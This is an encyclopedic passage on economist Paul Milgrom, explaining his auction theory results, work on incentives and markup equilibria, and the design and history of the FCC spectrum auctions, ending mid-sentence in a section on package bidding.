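# Paul Milgrom: auction theorist, spectrum auction designer and Nobel laureate

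## Career, and the basic ideas of auction theory

Paul Milgrom (born 1948) is an American economist at Stanford University. He works on auctions and, more broadly, on market design, the study and construction of the rules by which a market allocates goods and sets prices. He and Robert Wilson, his doctoral supervisor, devised the auction format that the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) first used in 1994 to sell radio spectrum. They shared the 2020 Nobel prize in economics. Milgrom has also written on contracts, firms, financial markets and game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each person's best choice depends on what others choose.

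In *Auction Research Evolving*, the published version of his Nobel lecture, Milgrom (2020) divided his auction work into three eras. In the first, which lasted about five years, he proved theorems about existing auction rules. In the second, which began in 1993, he designed new rules for the FCC. In the third and current era, he has used both computer science and economics to study sales in which some items may be worth more together than apart.

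### Education and posts

Milgrom earned a degree in mathematics from the University of Michigan in 1970 and then worked as an actuary, first in San Francisco and later at a consultancy in Columbus, Ohio. In *Paul R. Milgrom*, an autobiographical essay for the Nobel Foundation, he traced his taste for theoretical research on practical problems to Columbus, where he wrote two prize-winning papers for the Society of Actuaries' journal. He entered Stanford in 1975 to study for an MBA. Evan Porteus, who taught his methods class, wondered during one session how fast an approximation would approach the true value. Milgrom knew the answer, and Porteus told him to switch to a doctorate.

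Bengt Holmström, a graduate student a year ahead of him, advised him to get Wilson as his supervisor. In the telephone interview on the Nobel Prize's *Paul R. Milgrom* page, recorded just after the 2020 announcement, Milgrom said he had picked auctions mainly to do that. Wilson assigned new research in economic theory in his course, including one of his own papers on auctions, and Milgrom wrote a term paper that generalised it. Milgrom told the bank UBS that Wilson called the term paper almost a dissertation already and said Milgrom now only had to read the literature and summarise it. The term paper became the main chapter of his thesis and, in 1979, his first published article in economics. His doctorate, also from 1979, is in business, and he has no degree in economics.

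According to his Stanford University page, Milgrom was at Northwestern University from 1979 to 1983 and at Yale from 1983 to 1987, and has been at Stanford since then. He says in the autobiographical essay that he accepted Yale's offer in 1981 and moved his family in 1982, which is probably why some biographies start his Yale period a year earlier.

Northwestern mattered because of Milgrom's colleagues there, who included Holmström, whom he recruited, and Roger Myerson, both later Nobel laureates, as well as Nancy Stokey, Robert Weber and John Roberts. Few business schools then hired economists who did sophisticated theory, according to the Kellogg School of Management's *Former Northwestern Economics Professor Bengt Holmström Wins Nobel Prize* (2016). Kellogg, Northwestern's business school, was an exception. Myerson, who arrived in 1976, recalled in The Daily Northwestern's *former kellogg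 prof earns nobel prize in economic sciences* (2007) that the school was willing to hire game theorists, "not just me, but a lot of us".

The dominant theory of the time, general equilibrium, described the prices at which supply equals demand but explained little about how a market finds them. The Northwestern group instead modelled people who know different things and act on what they believe about one another. Milgrom told UBS that economic theory from before that era "was basically going to vanish". His own career suggests a less complete break. Teytelboym, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Auctions*, a survey of the two laureates' work, pointed out that Wilson and Milgrom first took up auctions as an alternative to the imaginary price-adjustment process of general equilibrium theory, then built practical auctions that closely resemble that process.

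Three of that survey's five authors (Shengwu Li, Mohammad Akbarpour and Piotr Dworczak) wrote their dissertations under Milgrom. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Paul Robert Milgrom* lists 29 doctoral students, among them Susan Athey and Joshua Gans (both 1995), Yeon-Koo Che (1991), Gillian Hadfield (1990) and Michihiro Kandori (1989). The true number is a little higher, since RePEc Genealogy, a similar register for economists, includes several names missing from that list. Milgrom still publishes, and the Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Paul R. Milgrom* page lists an article with Mitchell Watt in *The Review of Economic Studies* from September 2025.

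### Four ways to sell one item

Early auction theory dealt with the sale of a single item and compared four formats, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), the scientific background to the prize, sets out as follows:

- In an ascending or English auction, the price rises until nobody will go higher, and the last bidder wins and pays the final bid. Most online auctions of single objects work this way.
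- In a descending or Dutch auction, the price starts high and falls until somebody accepts it. The Aalsmeer market in the Netherlands sells around 20 million flowers a day like this.
- In a first-price sealed auction, each bidder hands in one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. Governments often award contracts and mining leases by this method.
- In a second-price sealed auction, the highest bidder also wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Search engines have sold advertising space under this rule.

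William Vickrey founded the field with two papers in 1961 and 1962. He analysed these formats for items with a private value, meaning that what the item is worth to one bidder does not depend on what anyone else knows. *The quest for the perfect auction* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2020) gives the example of a charity auction for dinner with a celebrity.

Vickrey noticed that the four formats reduce to two. In a Dutch auction a bidder makes a single decision, the price at which to shout "Mine", and learns nothing useful before the sale is over. He could equally submit that price in a sealed envelope, so the Dutch auction and the first-price auction are the same game. In an English auction a bidder decides when to stop. The bidder with the highest stopping price wins and pays roughly the price at which the last rival gave up. The English auction therefore matches the second-price auction,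 as long as the others' behaviour tells a bidder nothing about what the item is worth.

In the second-price auction, a bidder does best to bid her value, because her bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays if she does. If the dinner is worth $80 to her and she bids $60 against a best rival bid of $70, she misses a gain of $10. If she bids $100 against a rival's $90, she wins and loses $10. Bidding $80 avoids both mistakes whatever the others do. In the first-price auction, no bid is best whatever the others do. Bidding her full value can never earn a profit, so she has to bid less, and how much less depends on her guess about her rivals.

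### Revenue equivalence

Vickrey found that a seller earns as much on average by charging the winner the second-highest bid as by charging the highest. In a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids, bidders bid lower by exactly enough to cancel the difference.

Suppose two bidders have independent values, each equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100. In a second-price auction, both bid their values and the seller receives the lower one, which averages $33.33. In a first-price auction, if the rival bids half her value, a bid of b wins with probability 2b/100, and a bidder with value v expects a profit of (v − b) × 2b/100. This is largest at b = v/2, so the best response to a rival who bids half her value is to do the same. The seller then receives half of the higher value. The higher value averages $66.67, so the seller's average revenue is again $33.33.

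Myerson extended the result in 1981 to a much larger class of auctions. The derivation in Milgrom's lecture explains why the payment rule drops out. If a bidder with value zero never wins or pays, then the expected profit of a bidder with value v is

π(v) = ∫₀ᵛ P(s) ds,

where P(s) is the probability that a bidder with value s wins. If the highest value always wins among n bidders, P(s) is F(s)ⁿ⁻¹, where F(s) is the chance that any one rival's value lies below s. Nothing in that expression refers to who pays what. Every bidder therefore expects the same profit in each such auction. The item also goes to the same person each time, so the remainder, which is the seller's revenue, must be the same too. In the example the profit is v²/200 under either rule.

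The theorem has demanding conditions. Bidders must be risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about average profit. Their values must be private and drawn independently from the same distribution. They must also play equilibrium strategies, each bidding optimally given how the others bid, and the bidder with the highest value must win. Vickrey showed that when bidders are of different types, either sealed format may raise more money, and the first-price auction may sell to someone other than the bidder who values the item most. In his lecture, Milgrom defends such unrealistic assumptions, arguing that a good simplification clears away "the dust and smoke", provided that designers then adapt the lesson to their particular market. Used that way, the theorem serves as a checklist for finding which condition has failed when two formats raise different amounts.

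The evidence fits this reading. One study of US Forest Service sales found weak evidence that sealed bids raised more revenue, and later work found no significant difference. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences suggests that these sales did not meet the theorem's strict information conditions. That cannot explain why equivalence also failed in two laboratory tests of the early 1980s, because experimenters control what each subject's item is worth. The cause there must be how people bid. For instance, a later experiment found that subjects discover the right strategy more easily in an English auction than in a second-price auction, although the two are the same in theory.

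### Common values and the winner's curse

Wilson became interested in auctions through the oil industry. In his Nobel lecture, *Strategic Analysis of Auctions*, Wilson (2020) recalled a case study of offshore drilling leases in which the companies did not have private values in Vickrey's sense. The oil under a tract has a common value, which means that it is worth about the same to every bidder, but each can only estimate that value because none knows exactly how much oil there is.

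Common values create the winner's curse, in which the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's worth. For example, if a tract is worth $10 million, the geologists at five companies might estimate its value at $7, $9, $10, $11 and $13 million. These estimates are right on average, but the company with the $13 million estimate will probably win, and it will lose money if it bids close to that figure. A careful bidder therefore bases its bid on what the tract would be worth if every rival had made a lower estimate, since that is the only case in which it would win.

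Wilson built the theory in three papers. In 1967 he studied a sale in which one bidder knows the value and the other has only a rough idea of it. The informed bidder wins most of the time and can expect the larger profit, while the other has to randomise its bids. In 1969 he worked out how far bidders with equally good estimates should bid below those estimates in a first-price auction. In 1977 he asked whether the price in such an auction reveals the item's true value, and showed that under certain conditions the winning bid approaches that value as the number of bidders grows.

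Field data support the model well. Kenneth Hendricks and Robert Porter examined federal offshore leases next to tracts that some of the bidders already owned. The theory predicts that these neighbours, who know more about the geology, will make money on average, while outsiders will bid and win less often and roughly break even. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences calls the evidence for these predictions convincing. However, inexperienced subjects in laboratories often fall for the winner's curse, and Wilson, who consulted on offshore leases through the 1970s, found that decision makers were often more interested in "bidding to win" than in improving their estimates.

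Milgrom's term paper took up Wilson's 1977 result. Wilson had in effect assumed that, for every possible value of the item, a bidder might see evidence that rules out anything lower, and he later called his argument awkward for that reason. Milgrom found the exact condition under which the price converges to the value. For each possible value v and any number k, however large, there must be some evidence that is at least k times as likely when the item is worth v as when it is worth less. Bell-shaped measurement errors satisfy this condition, because a high enough reading makes a low value as improbable as one likes without ever ruling it out.

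Teytelboym and colleagues note that the price can come to match the item's value even though no single bidder observes that value exactly. Without evidence that strong, however, the winning bid will not settle on the true value, whatever strategies the bidders use and however many take part.

By the end of the 1970s, economists had one theory for purely private values and another for purely common ones. Most real sales involve both kinds of value. A house buyer, for example, cares about the floor plan and the resale price. In 1982, Milgrom and Weber published a theory that includes both earlier theories as special cases.

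### The Nobel prize and other honours

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded the 2020 prize "for improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats" and split the 10 million Swedish kronor equally between Milgrom and Wilson. The press release, *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2020* (2020), credits Wilson with developing the theory of common values and explaining why rational bidders bid below their own best estimates. It credits Milgrom with the general theory and with showing that a format brings the seller more when bidders learn about each other's estimates during the bidding. It credits both with the new formats for selling many related items at once. The Academy's popular account adds that Preston McAfee had a part in the first of these formats, and calls it unusual that "the same people developed the theory and the practical applications".

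Milgrom's earlier honours include election to the National Academy of Sciences in 2006, the Nemmers Prize in 2008, the BBVA Foundation's Frontiers of Knowledge prize in 2012 and, with Wilson and David Kreps, the John J. Carty Award in 2018. The American Economic Association made him a Distinguished Fellow in 2020.

Wilson gave Milgrom more of the credit for the spectrum auctions than the committee did. In a footnote to his lecture, he described his own contributions to the design as minor compared with Milgrom's invention of its procedural rules, above all the activity rule, which requires a bidder to keep bidding in each round or lose the right to bid later.

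## What Milgrom proved about auctions, information and incentives

At an auction of a painting, a bidder's rivals may know something she does not about whether it is genuine or what it will fetch later. *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding* (Milgrom and Weber, 1982) allows for this in a model that gives each bidder a single number, her estimate. The item's value to her can depend on her own estimate, on everyone else's, and on facts that no bidder sees, such as an appraisal only the seller holds. The private-value model is the special case in which the value depends only on her own estimate, and the common-value model is the special case in which it depends only on the hidden facts.

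### Affiliation

The main assumption is affiliation, a strong form of positive correlation. Roughly, a high estimate by one bidder makes high estimates by the others more likely. Take two bidders whose estimates can each be high (H) or low (L), and let f be the probability of each combination. Affiliation then means that

f(H,H) × f(L,L) ≥ f(H,L) × f(L,H).

If both estimates are high 40% of the time, both are low 40% of the time, and each of the two mixed cases occurs 10% of the time, the left side is 0.16 and the right side is 0.01. Independent estimates satisfy the condition with equality, so the theory covers them too.

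The general condition has the same form. Let z and z′ be any two possible lists of all the estimates and hidden facts, and let f be their joint probability density. Then

f(z ∨ z′) × f(z ∧ z′) ≥ f(z) × f(z′),

where z ∨ z′ takes the larger number at each position in the two lists and z ∧ z′ takes the smaller. Ordinary positive correlation is only an average tendency, whereas this inequality has to hold for every pair of lists. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites three empirical studies that support the assumption in the settings they examined.

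### Bidding when rivals know something

In a second-price auction with private values, a bidder simply bids her value. Here she does not know her value, and Milgrom and Weber showed that in equilibrium a bidder with estimate x bids

b(x) = E[V | my estimate is x and the highest rival estimate is x],

which is the average value of the item in the case where her strongest rival's estimate exactly equals her own. The reason is that a slightly higher bid changes the result only when it lifts her past a rival who was bidding almost the same amount. If everyone bids by the same rule, that rival has almost the same estimate. She should be willing to pay what the item is worth in that case and no more.

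Naive bidders also suffer the winner's curse when two of them have independent estimates, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the item is worth the sum of the two. A bidder with an estimate of 0.2 expects her rival's estimate to average 0.5, so she bids 0.7. If her rival is equally naive, she wins only when the rival's estimate is below 0.2. That estimate then averages 0.1, so the item is worth 0.3 on average, but she pays her rival's bid, which averages 0.6.

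The equilibrium bid in the second-price auction is 2x, or 0.4 for this bidder. If the rival has estimate y and bids 2y, this bidder pays 2y when she wins and gets an item worth x + y, for a profit of x − y. She therefore wants to win exactly when y is below x, which is when a bid of 2x wins. In a first-price auction the equilibrium bid is x. If the rival bids y, a bid of b wins with probability b, and the item is then worth x + b/2 on average. The expected profit is b × (x − b/2), which is largest at b = x.

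The seller earns 2/3 on average in both formats. In the second-price auction, the price is twice the lower estimate, and the lower estimate averages 1/3. In the first-price auction, the price is the higher estimate, which averages 2/3. The average revenues are equal because the estimates are independent, even though neither bidder knows what the item is worth.

When the bidders' estimates are affiliated, the two auctions no longer raise the same average revenue. Suppose each estimate is now the sum of a private part and a part common to both bidders, with all three parts independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Each bidder sees only her own total, and the item is still worth the sum of the two estimates. By Milgrom and Weber's formulas, a bidder with estimate x bids 2x in the second-price auction and 4x/3 in the first-price auction. The seller now receives an average of 5/3 from the second-price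 auction and 14/9 from the first-price auction, a difference of about 7%.

### The revenue ranking and the linkage principle

Milgrom and Weber proved that, throughout their model, an ascending auction raises on average at least as much as a second-price auction, which raises at least as much as a first-price auction. The Dutch auction remains equivalent to the first-price auction.

Economists call the explanation the linkage principle. A bidder with the lowest possible estimate expects to pay the same in every format if she wins, so revenue depends on how steeply a winner's expected payment rises with her estimate. In a first-price auction the winner pays her own bid, which her rivals' estimates do not affect, while in a second-price auction she pays a rival's bid. If estimates are affiliated, a bidder with a higher estimate should expect that rival to have bid more, even if she leaves her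 own bid unchanged. Her expected payment therefore rises faster than in a first-price auction, so the seller earns more and the bidders profit less.

An ascending auction links the price to more bidders' estimates. In Milgrom and Weber's version, the price rises continuously, everyone sees when a bidder drops out, and nobody who drops out can return. With n bidders, the first n − 2 to leave reveal their estimates by the prices at which they quit, and the last two then in effect play a second-price auction with that extra information. The final price therefore reflects every losing bidder's estimate. With only two bidders, nobody learns anything before the end, so the auction is equivalent to a second-price auction.

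Publishing the seller's own information, such as an expert appraisal, also ties the price to one more affiliated number, which raises it on average in all three formats. No other disclosure policy does better, including publishing only good news, because bidders who know the policy will take silence as a bad sign. In the related unraveling result, which Milgrom published in 1981, a seller who can prove what it knows ends up disclosing everything, because buyers assume the worst about whatever it leaves out. The appraisal result requires that bidders believe the seller, which Milgrom and Weber thought reasonable for an auction house with a reputation to protect.

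By the same logic, a bidder's profit depends more on how private her information is than on how accurate it is. If two oil companies hold the same geological report, they compete away all the profit from it, but a third company with a less accurate, independent estimate may still make money.

According to a rough estimate from 1967, at least 75% of the world's auctions used ascending bids. Milgrom and Weber suggested that their ranking might explain this. The popularity of ascending auctions is weak evidence for their theory, though, because these auctions are also easier for bidders to understand.

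### Where the ranking fails

The ranking assumes that bidders are symmetric and risk-neutral. Risk-averse bidders bid more in a first-price auction to reduce their risk of losing. With private values, risk aversion does not change bids in a second-price auction, so the first-price auction raises more if those values are also independent. When affiliation and risk aversion are both present, they have opposite effects, and Milgrom and Weber found no general ranking of the two sealed formats. The ascending auction still raises at least as much as the second-price auction if bidders' aversion to a given gamble does not depend on their wealth.

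The model also treats the bidders in each sale as strangers. Milgrom and Weber doubted that this assumption fit federal timber auctions, where the bidders were sawmill owners who belonged to the same trade association and met repeatedly.

The theory covers only one item, which is its most serious limit for Milgrom's later work. In *On The Failure of the Linkage Principle in Multi-Unit Auctions*, Perry and Reny (1999) gave an example in which the linkage principle fails in a Vickrey auction (the second-price auction extended to several units) with two bidders and two units. In such a sale, one bidder's offer for a second unit competes with the other's offer for a first unit, so even identical bidders do not compete on equal terms. A designer selling many items therefore cannot assume that releasing more information will raise more money.

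### Why people with private information might not trade

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved that under certain conditions private information gives people in financial markets no reason to trade. In their model, traders dislike risk, agree on how to interpret any news, and have already divided their assets so well that no further exchange could benefit one without hurting another. Each then receives private news. Suppose a trade is now acceptable to everyone, and that this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Then a promise to make that trade whenever such news arrived would have benefited them before the news came. The model assumes that no such improvement was available, so they cannot agree on the trade. For example, somebody who is offered a share at $50 should ask what the seller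 knows, and the seller should ask what a buyer who accepts knows.

People trade on information in enormous volumes, which seems to contradict the theorem. It allows trades that have another purpose, such as raising cash or insuring against a new risk, but it rules out pure speculation. Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021), a blog post, pointed out that nobody would then have an incentive to seek out private information either. The post suggests that the argument would have been more valuable as a proof that rational expectations, the assumption that traders make full use of everything prices reveal, leads to absurd results. Even if much of this is right, the theorem can still be useful, because it shows that any model of speculation must drop at least one of the theorem's assumptions. Morris (2009), in *Trade and Information*, a set of slides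 on the theorem, discusses the two that later work has relaxed most directly, shared prior beliefs and common knowledge.

### Reputation in repeated games

In the prisoners' dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If they play a known number of rounds, theory predicts that they will never cooperate. They will defect in the last round, so they have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the first. Yet people in experiments often cooperate for much of the game.

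Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, explained this by assuming that each player is rational but thinks there is a small chance that the other always plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. Suppose that mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points a round and mutual defection gives each 1, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Over 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, constant cooperation earns 300 points and constant defection earns 104. A player who tests the opponent by cooperating once loses only 1 point if that opponent always defects, so with a 10% chance of facing tit-for-tat, the test is clearly worth making. A rational opponent can work this out too, and so has good reason to act like a tit-for-tat player until near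 the end. The number of rounds in which either player defects stays below a fixed limit, however long the game lasts.

Andreoni and Miller tested the model in the laboratory in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it predicted behaviour well. The main objection is that the modeller chooses which kind of irrational player to allow. Later theorists showed that other choices can support almost any outcome, so the prediction of cooperation depends on assuming that players suspect each other of playing tit-for-tat in particular. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* offers a rival explanation without irrational players, proving that a very small doubt about the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible.

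### Paying for work that has several parts

In 1991, Milgrom and Bengt Holmström studied how an employer should pay someone whose job has more than one part. In the simplest version of their model, a worker who dislikes risk divides her time between two tasks and finds an hour of effort equally burdensome on either. The employer sees only imperfect measures of the results, and pays a fixed salary plus a rate for each unit of measured performance on each task. The worker will spend every hour on the task with the higher rate, so she does both only if the rates are equal. If the second task has no usable measure, its rate is zero, and an employer who wants both tasks done must set the first rate to zero as well. The best contract is then a fixed salary, provided that the worker is willing to put in some effort without a bonus. A school that pays teachers for test scores, for example, may find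 that they stop encouraging curiosity. The employer can also give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, and pay a bonus only to those who do the measurable ones.

This conclusion depends on the tasks competing for the worker's time. If effort on one task makes the other easier, a bonus for the first can help both. Only evidence about the job can show which case applies. The restriction to linear pay also needs justification. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1987 that such pay is optimal when a worker can watch the results build up and adjust her effort along the way, but their proof requires special assumptions about risk.

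In 1994 Milgrom and Chris Shannon published a general tool for such models, monotone comparative statics, which identifies when an increase in one quantity raises the best choice of another. It does not require smooth curves or diminishing returns.

### Prices for goods that come in lumps

Milgrom's work with Mitchell Watt returns to Walrasian equilibrium, the benchmark of general equilibrium theory, in which prices clear the market and everybody gets the bundle they like best at those prices. Such prices may not exist if production comes in lumps, as when a power station has a large start-up cost before it produces anything.

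Suppose two power stations can each produce up to 100 megawatt-hours. Starting the first costs $2,000 and starting the second costs $2,800, or $20 and $28 per megawatt-hour at full output. Once a station has started, producing more costs nothing. At a price of p dollars, buyers want 300 − 5p megawatt-hours, so at $28 they want 160. Just below that price only the first station runs and supply is 100, while just above it both run and supply is 200, so no price makes supply equal demand.

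In *A Walrasian Mechanism with Markups for Nonconvex Markets*, Milgrom and Watt (2025) solve this by charging buyers a fixed percentage more than sellers receive. In the example, sellers get $28 and buyers pay $40, a markup of 43%. The first station produces 100, the second has no incentive to run, and buyers want exactly 100. Everyone gets what they prefer at the prices they face, and no one has to subsidise the market. Milgrom and Watt call this a markup equilibrium, and one always exists if demand falls to zero at some high enough price and supply falls to zero at some low enough price. With no markup, it is an ordinary Walrasian equilibrium.

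Their first theorem limits how much such an outcome can waste. For any feasible allocation and any prices p,

welfare loss ≤ rationing loss + value at p of any unused production.

Welfare here is the total value to buyers minus the total cost to sellers. The rationing loss is how much better off participants would be in total if each could choose freely at p. The proof uses the fact that, at any prices, each participant's favourite choice is at least as good for them as their part in the best possible plan. The gains from these choices therefore add up to at least that plan's welfare, and subtracting the welfare of the actual allocation gives the bound. In the example, buyers would gain $360 if they could buy freely at $28, and nothing goes unused, so the loss is at most $360. The actual loss is $200, since running both stations would have produced $3,200 of welfare instead of $3,000.

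A 43% markup is large because the market has only two sellers. To find a small markup in a large market with many goods, Milgrom and Watt propose the following procedure:

1. Pick a trial markup α and divide all the buyers' reported values by 1 + α.
2. Smooth out the lumps, for example by treating a power station as if it could run at half capacity for half the cost.
3. Set aside a reserve of each good, then find the prices and quantities that maximise the scaled values minus costs. This is a convex optimisation, a kind of problem that computers can often solve quickly.
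4. Round each participant's quantity to a real choice that it likes best at those prices, and use the reserve to cover any shortfall.
5. Check that the buyers' payments cover the sellers', and search for the smallest α that passes.

The size of the reserve depends on the number of goods and the largest lump, but not on the number of participants. This gives the second theorem, that the total loss stays below a fixed amount as the market grows, so the markup and the percentage loss both shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the number of participants. The theorem assumes that the gains from trade grow with the market but the lumps do not.

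Two further theorems bound how much a participant can gain from a false report. Such a report helps only by shifting prices or the markup, and in a large market no single participant can shift them much. The possible gain falls at least about as fast as one over the square root of the number of participants. If supply and demand also respond strongly enough to prices, it falls almost as fast as one over the number of participants.

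Milgrom and Watt do not show that a markup is the best solution. Almost all of the procedure's waste comes from unused production, and they acknowledge that a single price with some rationing might do better in certain cases. Some electricity markets instead make "uplift" payments to producers whose fixed costs the price does not cover, which encourages producers to exaggerate those costs. Milgrom and Watt report a computational test by Ahunbay and colleagues (2024) on European wholesale electricity. The markup calculation ran considerably faster than a widely used method with uplift and lost little welfare, while the uplift payments left a substantial budget shortfall. The test assumed that producers told the truth under both systems, which probably made the uplift system look better than it is.

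## The auctions held: spectrum sales and the firm Auctionomics

For most of the twentieth century, the FCC charged nothing for radio licences. It held comparative hearings, in which rival applicants argued about who would serve the public best. Hearings could take years, so in the 1980s the agency gave out cellular licences by lottery. It received hundreds of thousands of applications, many from people with no plan to run a telephone network. John McMillan, an economist who advised the FCC, wrote in *Selling Spectrum Rights* (1994) that one obscure group won the licence for Cape Cod and sold it to Southwestern Bell for $41 million. Other winners left parts of their areas without service. RCR Wireless' *FCC’S AUCTION OF 14 UNSERVED CELLULAR AREAS NETS $1.8 MILLION* describes how the agency took back some of these unserved parts and auctioned them.

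Congress authorised auctions in 1993, and the FCC invited proposals. Much of the advice came from economists working for telephone companies that intended to bid. Milgrom and Wilson advised Pacific Bell, and McAfee advised AirTouch. Their proposals became the simultaneous multiple round auction, which sells many licences at once over repeated rounds and keeps them all open until bidding stops on every one. Edward Nik-Khah argued in *A Tale of Two Auctions* (2008) that the companies' interests shaped the design more than game theory did. But the companies wanted different rules, and the FCC had McMillan and its own economist, Evan Kwerel, to compare the proposals.

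### How the simultaneous auction works

The obvious alternative was to sell the licences one after another. RCA sold seven identical leases on satellite transponders this way in 1981. The first went for $14.4 million and the sixth for $10.7 million, because early bidders had to guess what the later leases would cost.

In each round of the simultaneous auction, bidders submit secret bids on the licences they want. The FCC then publishes the results. The highest bid on each licence becomes the standing bid, and anyone who wants that licence in the next round must beat it by a set increment, often 5% or 10%. All the licences stay open until a round passes with no new bids. A company that is outbid for Los Angeles in round 90 can still switch to San Francisco, and such switching keeps the prices of similar licences close.

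Without the activity rule, bidders would rather wait and watch, and the auction might never get going. The FCC gives each licence a size, which depends mainly on the population it covers, and each bidder's deposit limits the total size it may bid for. A bidder is active on a licence if it holds the standing bid or makes a new one. In the early sales, a bidder had to be active on a third of its total in the first stage, two-thirds in the second and all of it in the third. A company allowed to bid for licences covering 30 million people, but active on only 10 million in the second stage, would have its total cut to 15 million for the rest of the auction, since 10 is two-thirds of 15.

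In *Putting Auction Theory to Work* (2000), Milgrom gave conditions under which this procedure works well. The licences must be substitutes for every bidder, meaning that a higher price for one never makes a bidder want less of another. Each bidder must also bid straightforwardly, meaning that it always bids for the licences it likes best at current prices. The auction then ends near market-clearing prices, and the size of the bid increments limits how much value can be lost. Most criticisms of the format concern cases in which one of these conditions fails.

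### The first sales

The first sale, from 25 to 29 July 1994, offered ten nationwide licences for advanced paging. According to the FCC's *Completed Spectrum Auctions*, it lasted 47 rounds and winning bids totalled $617,006,674. Peter Cramton reported in *Money Out of Thin Air* (1995) that the five largest licences, which were practically identical, each sold for $80 million. The designers had hoped for such equal prices, which were a clear improvement on RCA's result.

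| Simultaneous auction | Dates | Licences won | Rounds | Net winning bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationwide narrowband | July 1994 | 10 of 10 | 47 | $617.0 million |
| Regional narrowband | Oct–Nov 1994 | 30 of 30 | 105 | $392.7 million |
| Broadband, A and B blocks | Dec 1994–Mar 1995 | 99 of 99 | 112 | $7.02 billion |
| Broadband, C block | Dec 1995–May 1996 | 493 of 493 | 184 | $10.07 billion |
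| Broadband, D, E and F blocks | Aug 1996–Jan 1997 | 1,472 of 1,479 | 276 | $2.52 billion |
| Wireless Communications Service | Apr 1997 | 126 of 128 | 29 | $13.6 million |

These figures are winning bids, not money received. The difference matters most for the C block, which the FCC reserved for smaller firms and allowed them to buy in instalments. Several of the largest winners, including NextWave, went bankrupt before paying most of what they owed. The generous credit probably did more to cause these bankruptcies than the bidding rules did.

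### Exposure, demand reduction and signals

Some licences are worth more together than apart, so a bidder who wants a set risks winning only part of it, which economists call the exposure problem. Suppose a national company would pay $10 million for a pair of licences but nothing for either one alone. A local company would pay $6 million for either licence but needs only one. The national company should get both, but the local company keeps bidding on whichever is cheaper, so the two prices rise together. Once each passes $5 million, the pair costs more than it is worth to the national company. If the national company stops bidding then, it may have to pay over $5 million for one licence that is worthless to it alone. It loses less by bidding until the local company quits at $6 million, which means paying $12 million for a pair it values at $10 million. If it foresees this, it may never bid,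 and the local company gets a licence for almost nothing. No prices would clear this market, because each licence must cost at least $6 million to keep the local company out, and the national company won't pay $12 million for the pair.

Demand reduction can occur even when licences are substitutes. Suppose there are two identical licences, each worth $10 million to a large company, and a small company wants one and values it at $8 million. If the large company bids for both, it pays $8 million for each and makes a $4 million profit. If it bids for only one from the start, the price stays near zero and it makes almost $10 million. The seller then earns almost nothing, and one licence goes to the company that values it less.

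Public bids also let companies send each other messages. In the sale of the D, E and F blocks, US West was competing with McLeod for Rochester, Minnesota, which was market number 378. US West then outbid McLeod on two licences in Iowa with bids ending in that number, $313,378 and $62,378. McLeod understood the threat and stopped bidding for Rochester. Cramton and Jesse Schwartz found in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* that only a small fraction of the bidders in that sale regularly used such codes or retaliated like this, but those few won more than 40% of the spectrum and paid significantly less for it than other bidders.

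The FCC responded by making bidders choose from a menu of set amounts, so they could no longer put codes in the digits of their bids. In its 2008 sale of the 700 MHz band, it also hid who had made each bid until the auction ended. This makes threats harder, but it also makes bids less informative, because nobody knows whether a bid came from a well-informed company. In Milgrom and Weber's theory, open bidding helps the seller because bidders learn from one another, and hiding identities reduces how much they can learn.

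Paul Klemperer, who helped design Britain's sale of mobile licences in 2000, argued in *What Really Matters in Auction Design* (2002) that collusion and a shortage of bidders do far more damage than errors in the finer points of theory. Britain and the Netherlands held similar ascending auctions within months of each other. Britain had four existing operators and offered five licences, so at least one newcomer was sure to win. Thirteen companies took part, and the sale raised about €650 per person. The Netherlands also offered five licences but already had five operators. Most newcomers stayed away, and the sale raised about €170 per person.

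The 1997 Wireless Communications Service sale supports Klemperer, because it used the same basic format as the FCC's multi-billion-dollar auctions but raised only $13.6 million. Still, the seller also decides how many licences to offer and what minimum price to set, and in the Dutch case a different number of licences might have attracted more bidders. The disagreement is therefore partly about which design decisions deserve the most attention. Revenue is also an incomplete test, because the FCC wanted above all for licences to go to the companies that would use them best.

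### Bids on packages

Package bidding deals with the exposure problem. The national company in the earlier example could offer $7 million for the pair and nothing for either licence alone, and it would win. An auction that takes bids on bundles and computes which set of bids to accept is called a combinatorial auction. It needs a rule for what winners pay, and the natural extension of Vickrey's second-price rule works badly. Suppose one company offers $10 million for a pair of licences, and two smaller companies offer $10 million for one licence each. The smaller companies win. Vickrey's rule charges each winner the loss its presence causes to the other bidders. If either small company had stayed away, the others could have obtained $10 million of value, which is what they obtain anyway. Each winner therefore pays nothing, even though a rival offered $10 million. Lawrence Ausubel and Milgrom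 discussed this defect in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* (2006).

Ausubel, Cramton and Milgrom offered an alternative the same year in *The Clock-Proxy Auction*. It has two phases:

1. In the clock phase, the auctioneer announces a price for each type of licence and bidders reply with the quantities they want. Prices rise wherever demand exceeds supply, so bidders learn roughly which packages they can afford.
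2. In the proxy phase, each bidder enters its values for packages into a software agent. The agents bid against one another in rounds, each going for the package that would currently bring its owner the most profit.

If bidders report their values truthfully, the result lies in the core, meaning no group of bidders could offer the seller a better deal. In the example, the two small companies would have to pay at least $10 million between them.

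The activity rule changes as well. If a bidder asks for quantities x at prices p, and later for quantities x′ at prices p′, then

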